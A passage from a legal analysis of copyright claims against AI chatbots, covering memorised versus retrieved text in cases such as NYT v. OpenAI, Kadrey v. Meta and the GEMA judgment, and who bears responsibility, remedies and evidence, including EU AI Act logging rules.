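*The New York Times* alleges copying through both memorisation and retrieval in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. Its December 2023 complaint gives 100 examples of copying from the weights, in which GPT-4 received the opening of an article and continued it with long passages of the original. The newspaper also alleges that Microsoft's Bing chatbot and ChatGPT's browsing tool retrieved articles and reproduced or closely summarised them.

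OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had put parts of its own articles in the prompts. Both points are relevant to how often ordinary users would receive such text, but a long match is still good evidence of memorisation if the matching text wasn't in the prompt and the model had no search tool.

Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed in April 2025. In January 2026, he upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and disclose only conversations involving the claimants' works. The full sample lets the claimants estimate how often the chatbot reproduces journalism in ordinary use. They would also need to know whether the chatbot had searched the web, and what text it had received, to distinguish retrieved passages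 from memorised ones.

In Kadrey v. Meta, authors sued Meta in California over the training of its Llama models. According to Taylor Wessing, the expert used prompts designed to bring out memorised text but couldn't get any model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. In June 2025, the court treated this as evidence that Llama wasn't a substitute for the books. This mattered because market harm is central to fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. The court didn't consider whether the weights themselves were a copy.

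Meta had also trained the models not to output certain text, which can suppress a memorised passage without removing it from the weights. The expert's result is therefore better evidence of what users could get from Llama than of what its weights contained.

### Who could have prevented the copying

Three parties may share responsibility for a copied passage: the developer who trained the model, the operator who runs the chatbot or agent and chooses its tools, and the user who gives it a task. The table shows where responsibility, remedies and evidence most naturally lie for each route.

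| | Text recalled from the weights | Text copied through a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Best placed to prevent it | The developer, who chose the training data | The operator, who chose the tools and the sites they can reach |
| Suitable remedies | A licence for training, a filter on the output, or retraining without the text | Blocking the source, limits on quotation, or a licence for retrieval |
| Main holder of the evidence | The developer, who has the training data and the weights | The operator, who has the transcript |

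OpenAI and Google both develop and operate their chatbots, so the courts in the European cases didn't have to divide responsibility between developer and operator. By contrast, a small company that builds an agent on someone else's model can control what the agent opens and filter what it writes, but can't inspect the training data. If the agent recites a protected text from its weights, it seems fairer to hold the developer responsible, though the company may still be liable for publishing the text.

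The Munich court rejected OpenAI's attempt to blame users, because OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and run them, and GEMA's questions had been very simple. There is a stronger case for holding users responsible when they do more of the work, such as by pasting in half a song and asking for the rest, or by telling an agent to get round a paywall. In the chardet licence dispute, Blanchard asked Claude to open some of the old files and published the resulting code himself, so he had more control over the copying than someone who asks a chatbot for a refrain.

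For retrieval, Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if the copying is inherent in the provider's business model or if the provider hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent it. KIberblick notes that the opinion doesn't specify those measures and suggests some likely ones, including instructions not to quote, limits on the length of copied passages and a comparison of the answer with the original. An operator could automate that comparison, because the retrieved page is still available when the answer is ready. Text recalled from the weights is harder to screen, because the operator would need a separate collection of protected works to compare it with.

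### Remedies for each route

A filter can stop a chatbot from displaying a memorised song, but it leaves the song in the weights. Under the GEMA judgment, a filter would address the copying in the output but not the copy in the model. To address the copy in the model, OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics, probably by retraining the model, or get a licence, which can also cover the output.

Neither retraining a model nor blocking a website deals with both memorisation and retrieval, so a publisher who objects to both training and retrieval has to object to each separately. According to KIberblick, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a shared signal against AI training in robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors to a website may read. The signal doesn't cover retrieval.

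Blocking retrieval can also hurt the publisher. Schrepel cites Szpunar's observation that Google uses the same bots to index pages for search and to fetch them for its chatbot. A site that blocks these bots may become harder to find on Google and lose readers. Szpunar nevertheless concludes that publishers have a strong bargaining position, because chatbots depend on their articles to give accurate answers about the news.

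Schrepel disagrees, arguing that a chatbot provider can replace a publisher it loses, while the publisher risks losing most of its audience. This objection is persuasive for a site such as Like Company's, whose local news and advertising income give it little leverage. It's weaker for a publisher with exclusive reporting or for a chatbot provider that doesn't also run a dominant search engine.

### Who holds the evidence

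Outsiders can test what a model reproduces, as GEMA did, but they usually can't establish what was in its training data. GEMA didn't have to, because both sides agreed on what the data included. Like Company had no such agreement, and Szpunar found no support for its claim about training. He points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of large models to publish a summary of their training data, which could help rightholders check whether a developer has respected their objections. But a summary will seldom be detailed enough to show whether the data included a particular article, such as the one about dolphins in Like Company's case.

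Publishers have more evidence of their own about retrieval than about memorisation, because their servers record visits from bots. A visit from one of Google's shared bots is ambiguous, since it may have served the search index, a chatbot's answer or both. The chatbot may also use a stored copy of the page, in which case the server records no visit when the user asks the question.

A publisher can get better evidence by adding a harmless invented detail to one of its own articles and asking the chatbot about the subject soon afterwards. If the detail appears in the answer, the chatbot almost certainly retrieved the page. The publisher would have to do this before any dispute about a particular answer, because the result shows only what the chatbot does at the time of the test.

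To find out about past answers, claimants mostly need a court to order the operator to disclose its records. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to provide information, and also ordered Suno to disclose the scale of its use. A company under such an order can hand over only the records it has kept.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in regulated products. Providers and the organisations that use the systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

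The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring or lending, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary coding agents and chatbots that answer questions about the news will generally fall outside both groups, so the duties wouldn't have required a log of the dolphin answer even if they had already applied.

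Where the Act does apply, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working, but they generally don't have to contain the full text that the system read. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, for which the log must include the input data that led to a match. A hiring system's log might therefore record that an agent opened an applicant's website, but not what the agent read there.

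If the provider saves the full text as well, the log could show whether a false claim about the applicant was in something the agent read. This would help decide whether the employer should stop using an unreliable source or the developer should look for a fault in the model. Even if the claim wasn't in the text, the log couldn't prove that the model had recalled it, because the model might have drawn a mistaken inference from accurate pages.

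Six months is also short compared with how long litigation can take. Like Company's claim goes back to June 2023, and the case was still undecided more than three years later. Under a six-month rule, a company could have deleted its log of an answer from June 2023 before the end of that year, unless another law or a court order required it to keep the log.
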